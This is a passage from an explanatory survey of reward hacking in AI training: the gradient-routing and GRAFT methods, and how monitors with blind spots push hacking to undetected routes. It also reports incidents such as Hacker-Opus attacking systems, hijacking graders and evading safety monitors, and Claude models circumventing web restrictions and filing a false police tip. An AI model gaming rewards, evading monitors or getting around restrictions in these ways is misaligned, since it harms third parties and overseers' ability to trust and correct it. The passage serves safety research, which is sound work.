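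Opryshko and colleagues filter updates with the forecasts described earlier. Each forecast requires training two temporary copies of the agent, so the agent makes one only when an experience's reward differs noticeably from what its learned reward model predicts. If the agent's estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the filter never accepts an experience that lowers the forecast true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that raises it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

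In one of the grid worlds, discarding rejected experiences worked better than keeping them with a large penalty, the opposite of the LeetCode result. The penalized experiences stayed in the training data and kept the hack from appearing in the forecasts, so the filter could no longer detect it reliably.

The filter may also matter less than Opryshko and colleagues' main results suggest. An agent that skipped the check and kept the reward model learned from its hack-free initial data matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter also cannot reject a hack that the agent's estimates already rate highly. If the reward model has learned that collecting powerups is valuable, the agent will accept experiences that teach the boat to circle to collect them.

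### Routing updates to weights that designers can delete

A hack that a filter misses can still change every trainable weight. Gradient routing limits which weights an example can update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to collect an unwanted ability in one part of a network and then delete that part.

In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_j$ from example $x$ is

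$$\Delta\theta_j \;\propto\; -\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $L(x)$ is the training loss. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps to produce the output, and the mask affects only what the network learns from it.

In a talk also called *Gradient Routing*, a supervisor of the project explains why the team did not simply penalize the unwanted ability. A penalty on some of the data could lead the model to keep the ability but stop showing it in the situations that data covers.

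Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons to the model, routed updates from certain words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

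They explain the advantage over filtering with a hypothesis they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help the network predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same features. The effect disappeared when the separate region processed only its own labelled examples, which supports this explanation.

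In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge a model stores outside the weights reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, about 144 million Spanish tokens could update any weight. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under one million Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of these two token counts, was below 1%, and it was lower in larger models. But the labels were missing at random, and the models were small and were not trained with reinforcement learning.

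Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning. In a small grid, an agent could end an episode at a diamond, as the designers wanted, or at a ghost. The designers could check which one it had reached only on certain squares, and the agent could see which squares those were. An agent penalized for every ghost they observed learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and seek nearby ghosts elsewhere.

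With routing, training on an observed diamond updated one module of the network, and training on an observed ghost updated another. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module, and the agent headed for diamonds even on unobserved squares. Routing with 5% of squares observed did about as well as the other methods with six times as many. The diamond module happened to behave coherently on its own, but Cloud and colleagues say this will not always be the case.

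### Two adapters, one of them temporary

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to language models, in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It has six steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add two adapters, each made of extra neurons in every layer. The retain adapter will stay in the finished model, and the forget adapter will not.
2. With both adapters switched on, sample several answers to each prompt and compute their proxy rewards.
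3. Run the monitor on the answers, without changing any reward.
4. Let unflagged answers update both adapters and flagged answers update only the forget adapter.
5. Alongside this, switch off the forget adapter and train the retain adapter by itself on anchor tasks, which ideally offer no way to hack.
6. After training, delete the forget adapter.

Let $U$ be the unflagged answers, $F$ the flagged ones, $A$ the answers to anchor tasks and $N$ the total number of answers. Write $\ell_{R+F}$ for the total training loss with both adapters on and $\ell_R$ for the loss with only the retain adapter on. The gradients for the two adapters are

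$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\big[\ell_{R+F}(U) + \ell_R(A)\big], \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\big[\ell_{R+F}(U) + 2\,\ell_{R+F}(F)\big].$$

The flagged answers don't count toward the first adapter's gradient and count double toward the second's. Doubling keeps their total effect the same, since they update only one of two equally large adapters. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would indirectly act as a reward.

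GRAFT also changes how advantages are calculated, by leaving flagged samples out of the average reward. Suppose the coding agent produces a correct fix, a flagged patch that replaces the tests, and two failed attempts, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average without the flagged patch is ⅓, so before the usual rescaling, the fix has an advantage of +⅔ and each failure has −⅓. The flagged patch also has +⅔, but this strengthens only the forget adapter. If the average included the flagged patch, the other three advantages would add up to −0.5, and Ward and colleagues found that such a negative total made the retain adapter less stable.

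Anchor training is included because the finished model will run without the forget adapter. Ordinary training steps always use both adapters, so they don't directly train the retain adapter to produce good answers alone.

Ward and colleagues used extra neurons because LoRA separated the two kinds of behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, so training on unflagged answers tends to update both adapters in similar directions.

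### Results on editable tests

Ward and colleagues' main experiment used the arithmetic game in which Qwen3-8B could edit its own test, with a monitor that detected only trivial replacement tests. They used LeetCode problems that the model could not hack as the anchor. The table counts every kind of hack, including those the monitor could not detect.

| Training | Answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
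| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor training | 0.4% |

GRAFT also improved the model's arithmetic, raising its success rate from 60% to 79% in a version of the game without a test to edit. Deleting half of the trained weights might reduce hacking on its own, but doing so without routing left a hacking rate of 22%, so most of GRAFT's advantage came from sending flagged answers to one adapter.

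Before deletion, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers, but it never used the hacks that the monitor missed. The penalized model had switched to one of those hacks after losing its usual one. Under GRAFT, the usual hack kept earning reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find another.

Other methods came close to GRAFT in an easier version of the game, where half of the prompts made hacking impossible. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT there. It trains the model with an instruction saying that hacking is acceptable or expected, then removes the instruction after training.

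The forget adapter seems to have learned something broader than replacing tests in the arithmetic game. With both adapters on, the model hacked about 40% of LeetCode problems in a version with editable tests, compared with 11.5% before training. It mostly hard-coded the expected answers, which it could not have learned to do in the arithmetic game. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to about 10%. But in four of five versions with less similar prompts, the forget adapter barely changed the hacking rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by three to seven percentage points.

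### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six simple environments. In one of them, the model answers questions about household objects. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and on questions about colour, each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earns another 0.1. The monitor recognises all of these words except "indeed".

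When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model learned to consistently say "indeed". Across the six environments, excluding flagged answers also led the model to hack almost only in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method they tested, and the model still got better at the intended tasks.

Anchor training mattered much more here. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below its starting level in a third. The researchers had trouble designing anchor tasks that such a weak model could learn from, so they mostly used the same environment with a penalty on flagged answers. The retain adapter therefore got some training against the monitor, though with far fewer answers than the penalized model.

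The choice of environments also favoured GRAFT. Ward and colleagues adjusted them until ordinary training produced plenty of detectable hacking and a penalty failed to stop undetectable hacking. They did not tune the environments to GRAFT's results, but they did not measure how often such conditions arise in practice.

When the monitor had the opposite blind spot, GRAFT still mostly prevented hacking in two environments, because the monitor caught a substantial share of it. But in an environment about adding numbers, the finished model hacked about 60% of the time.

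### Fine-tuning on transcripts that contain hacks

In a third experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of other models completing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained hacks. The researchers labelled a random fifth of those, so about 44% of the unlabelled transcripts still contained hacks. The labelled transcripts updated only the forget adapter.

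They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that asked it to cheat the grader.

| Training | Hacked when the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Fine-tuned on transcripts with every hack removed | About 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Surprisingly, it hacked less than the original model. This may be because the retain adapter had to counteract the forget adapter on honest transcripts, which would leave it biased against hacking once the forget adapter was removed.

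This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment. Each method had one training run, and the model had one attempt per task with the cheating prompt. Without a prompt to cheat, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and training two adapters without routing led to more honest solutions than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues add that it may not be desirable for a model to ignore an instruction to hack, because it is then failing to follow its user.

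### Why GRAFT might work and when it fails

Unflagged hacks still update the retain adapter, so it is not obvious why the finished model does not learn them. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it would protect the retain adapter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empting exploration | A model that already earns reward through flagged hacks gains less from unflagged ones, so it tries fewer of them. | This fits the arithmetic game. It cannot explain the fine-tuning result, where the transcripts were fixed, or the small environments where unflagged hacks appeared throughout training. |
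| Inoculation | The forget adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, so each one causes only a small update. | A forget adapter trained in advance and then frozen worked less well than GRAFT, so this is probably not the whole explanation. |
| Absorption | Unflagged hacks strengthen hacking features in the forget adapter and leave the retain adapter largely alone. | Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the Spanish weights. Ward and colleagues did not find a clear separation of this kind in exploratory tests. |

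If GRAFT works mainly by pre-empting exploration of other hacks, its protection during longer training depends on the flagged hack continuing to earn reward. On a task where that hack is unavailable, the model could start exploring others, and those would update both adapters.

GRAFT can also fail by preventing the model from learning the task. In one version of a sorting environment, the model learned to copy the list on every prompt instead of sorting it, so training had no honest answers to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made copying less rewarding. The model may also store useful skills in the forget adapter and lose them at the end.

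The model can still hack after the forget adapter is deleted if what the adapter learned from flagged hacks does not generalize to unflagged ones. Ward and colleagues did not test GRAFT with a language model as the monitor, and their reinforcement learning experiments covered only tasks with a single answer.

### Random errors and blind spots

A penalty worked well in most of the LeetCode runs but moved hacking to another route in the arithmetic game. The earlier formula suggests that the difference depends on which hacks a monitor misses, as well as how many.

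Suppose a model uses two kinds of hack equally often, replacing the test and removing a rule from it. One monitor misses half of all hacks at random. Another catches every replaced test and no removed rules. Both monitors catch half of the hacks at first. With the random monitor, $d$ is 0.5 for each hack, so any penalty above $2R$ makes both hacks worse than failing honestly. With the other monitor, $d$ is 1 for replaced tests and 0 for removed rules, so removing a rule gains $R$ however large the penalty.

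Training then shifts the model toward the hack that is still rewarded, and the second monitor's detection rate falls from half to zero. The first monitor still detects half of the remaining hacks. Ward and colleagues got similar results with every penalty size they tried in the arithmetic game, as the formula predicts.

The LeetCode environment also gave the model fewer other ways to hack the reward. The only known loophole was to define a new grading function, and the perfect monitor caught this however the function was written, because it compared the result with the real tests. The randomly degraded monitors made errors at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. The penalty that worked in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game had no blind spot either.

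Real monitors probably make both kinds of error. The language model had a blind spot for long answers, which one policy seemed to learn to exploit. The penalties still worked with both the probe and the language model, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only a few runs of 200 steps each with one loophole.

In the small environments, Ward and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error by making the monitor miss 50%, 75% or 90% of the hacks it could normally recognise, chosen at random, while leaving its blind spot in place. GRAFT led to less hacking than a fixed penalty at every miss rate, but it often reduced task performance more. The researchers suggest that developers weigh the risk that a model will exploit the monitor against the more effective learning that a penalty can allow. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

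### Routing without labels

GRAFT still needs a monitor that detects some of the hacks. In July 2026, a researcher with a single GPU tried to do without a monitor, again using Qwen3-4B and the LeetCode loophole.

The researcher calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the hacked and honest solutions in about 20 pairs, and used this direction to decide which answers to route. This seemed to eliminate hacking, but so did a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves. The researcher had added hacks written by another model to speed up training, and almost any meaningful direction could separate those from Qwen's own answers. Without the added hacks, the directions were too inaccurate for routing.

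The next attempt used no router. The researcher initialized one half of an adapter in the hacking direction and the other half in the opposite direction, then trained both normally, hoping that hacks would mainly strengthen the hacking half. With both halves on, the trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the hacking half reduced this to 19.5%, a relative drop of about 63%.

It is unclear how much of this drop came from separating hacks from honest solutions. When the researcher reversed the starting directions, the model still hacked only 22% of the time after deletion, compared with 19.5% with the original directions. Each test used 32 prompts, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of what the model had learned.

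## Evidence from production training and deployed agents

Most of the training experiments described so far used a fairly small model and one known loophole. Companies that train commercial models use many kinds of tasks and apply several limits at once. Their reports can show whether reward hacking persists despite those limits, but seldom which limit made a difference, because developers rarely publish a run without that limit.

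### What models learn from hackable training tasks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two studies in which it deliberately let a model hack its reward. In the first, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. An environment consists of a task and the files, tools and grader the agent works with.

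After the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* adds that it became less honest in other areas. The researchers taught the model how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what follows from reward hacking than of how often ordinary training leads to it.

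Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then looked for the same effect outside a company's production training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report finding it to some extent. They released their code and some of the trained models, which lets others check the result.

If hacking spreads in this way, the few hacks that a limit lets through may do more harm indirectly than directly. A coding agent that special-cases one test in a hundred does little damage to the code, but being rewarded for it could affect the agent's other work.

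### Eighty environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable

The second study is the closest thing to a published production run without the usual protections. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments. Models had hacked some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. The researchers call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

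The tests were simulated cybersecurity exercises, some modelled on real incidents. A separate language model generated the result of every action, so the actions caused no real harm.

| Simulation | What Hacker-Opus did |
|---|---|
| The prompt said that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target | Attacked another organisation's systems, even after describing them as real |
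| A copy of an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had reported | Stole credentials, spread through the computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key and tried to hijack the grader |
| Notes showed that an earlier agent had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons | Attacked Hugging Face to get the answer key, after checking that the site appeared real |

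Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when a grader would reward it. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

These behaviours all served to satisfy the grader or get a high score, a goal the model expressed strongly in its written reasoning. When a test had no clear grader, or no harmful action that would earn reward, the model appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. Its misbehaviour was therefore narrower than what the press reported of the 2025 model, which sabotaged safety tools.

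Hacker-Opus's starting model never made an unauthorized attack in these tests, so the added training very probably caused the change. That training included both a lot of reinforcement learning and a lot of hacking. Training the same starting model on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate their effects.

Hacker-Opus is probably also an extreme case, because all of its environments were hackable. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% for problems of any kind, including broken tasks unrelated to hacking. But Anthropic had already been monitoring environments for several generations of models, so an unchecked mix would presumably contain more faults.

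Ordinary alignment evaluations barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from a well-behaved model, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on tests of finished models. One of the researchers concluded that developers will need new methods, such as examining a model's internal activity.

### How Anthropic limits its own training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the protections that Hacker-Opus lacked. Most of them control which environments can reward the model, and are more like read-only tests and graders than like adapters or KL penalties.

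Anthropic began serious monitoring for reward hacking with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to hack its rewards in ways the company did not notice until late in training. It started with a few classifiers and progressed to an automated review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026, this monitoring led Anthropic to undo three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had apparently learned in environments that had one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restored a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again. Like deleting GRAFT's forget adapter, a rollback removes unwanted behavior, but it also discards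 any useful skills the model gained in those three days.

By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes for about a month, required environments to meet a common specification, and made every repaired environment pass a new review before it returned to training.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A monitor's detection rate can therefore overstate the protection it gives, because people also have to act on its warnings.

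After security incidents in the summer, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. It had already built a similar classifier for evaluations, which blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The penalized agent in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting world had such an incentive and learned to tamper in ways its detector missed.

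Anthropic considers this work a major reason why its released models are less prone to dangerous reward seeking. It ran the same cybersecurity simulations on several of them, and none misbehaved as much as Hacker-Opus. This is evidence that the protections work as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the rollback, the repairs or the classifiers mattered most. The released models also had other training that Hacker-Opus may have lacked.

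Two changes aim to reduce the consequences of hacking as well as its frequency. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour substantially reduced both hacking and reward seeking. Qi and colleagues also recommend inoculation prompting, because developers cannot prevent every hack. Such remedies may be less complete than they look, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broad misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

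### Hacking rates in system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tasks that cannot be completed honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card, compares how often Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked on these tasks.

| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
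|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Ordinary | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Discourages hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Ordinary | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Discourages hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Hacking clearly persisted in Mythos Preview despite the rollback and years of attention to the problem. It was less common than in Opus 4.6, but the two models differ in far more than their training limits, so the table cannot show what caused the improvement. Instructions had no consistent effect either. The prompt against hacking cut Mythos Preview's rate on programming tasks by almost half but Opus 4.6's by only a sixth, and on the graphical tasks Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the prompt than without it.

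Other unwanted behaviour in the card includes inventing input data, citing sources the model had not consulted and reading an explicit rule narrowly to get around it. All of it seemed aimed at completing the task, and evaluators saw no sign of an unexpected goal behind it.

Rates from ordinary use look very different. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that these were also aimed at finishing the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have accessed, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

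The two kinds of figure are compatible, because most ordinary requests have an honest solution. A monitor's count also includes only the incidents it detects. Even a rate just under 0.01% could mean almost 1,000 incidents a day for a service that handles ten million completions a day.

Test results may also be too favourable if models can tell they are being tested. OpenAI found that o3 and its newer models reasoned more about their own situation in many environments as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. It notes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced some alignment test results.

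OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks one form of this, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Developers generally try not to base rewards on this written reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

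### Hacking while the weights stay frozen

A reward usually can't change a model's weights while people are using it. Feedback can still change the model's behavior, because the model reads it before writing its next answer. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that repeated feedback can drive a model to exploit a proxy within a single conversation. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

*COBALT* (2026) tested coding models by giving them feedback from faulty test cases. The models could revise only their own code, as in the read-only condition of *ImpossibleBench*. Even the latest models hacked a considerable number of times by changing their code to fit the faulty tests.

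For example, suppose a task asks for a function that adds two numbers, and a faulty test expects 2 and 3 to give 6. The model writes a correct function and gets an error message because the function returned 5 instead of 6. On its next attempt, the model adds a special case for those two inputs and passes. The model's weights have not changed, and it might have left the function alone if it had never seen the error message.

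Some of these revisions are not clearly hacks, because a failed test is reasonable evidence about what the user wants when the written task is vague. But when the task is as clear as adding two numbers, the model is fitting its code to a score that it has good reason to think is wrong.

Repetition can produce hacking even if the model learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task honestly, hacks it in 5% of attempts and keeps trying until the tests pass. The chance that it has hacked the task within 20 attempts is

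$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Retrying failed actions in a loop selects for hacks much as best-of-$n$ sampling would, which matters for agents that work unattended for a long time. The Mythos Preview card mentions a tendency to retry failed actions hundreds of times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of hacking, the chance of at least one hack in 300 attempts is about 95%.

Freezing the weights therefore still leaves the conversation and the retry loop open to optimization. Designers could limit this by capping the number of attempts, reporting failures in less detail, or letting the agent stop and say that a test looks wrong. The last option greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, without any change to the weights.

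### Getting around restrictions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories, and Rijo (2026) gives some details in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

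| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server belonged to a university |
| Submitting a sensitive form that the model should have left alone | An invented tip to a police department |
| Reaching data behind an access token or a fee | Querying a state agency's database without paying |
| Using link-shortening services | Getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages |

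The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The police responded that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

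Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July. It first searched cybersecurity evaluations, then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it searched, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the report. The review was still under way in October and had expanded to the company's own everyday use of Claude and to training environments with internet access.

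Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tool blocked every case in the report. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew about them and the next workaround may look different.

The link-shortening cases most resemble reward hacking moving elsewhere. The tool's limits blocked direct access to a page, and the model reached it through a shortened link. A shortened link gives the page a second address, so a restriction that depends on the address may no longer apply.

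The report does not show that reward training taught Claude to do this, because it describes what finished models did without comparing them with versions that had less reinforcement learning or were trained in cleaner environments. In at least one case, the instructions explain part of the behaviour, since a model told to invent and perform tasks on random web pages will eventually reach a form it should not submit. A model may also misjudge whether a website is real.

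According to Anthropic, several causes combined in the July incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor's environment was mistakenly left open to the internet, although the prompt said the models had no internet access. One fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It suspects flawed training environments contributed, but says cheating in training is not the only cause.

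The Hacker-Opus experiment makes that suspicion plausible because training on hackable environments produced similar and worse behaviour in simulation. Testing it for the October cases would require replaying the same tasks, with simulated websites, on versions of each model from before and after reinforcement learning.
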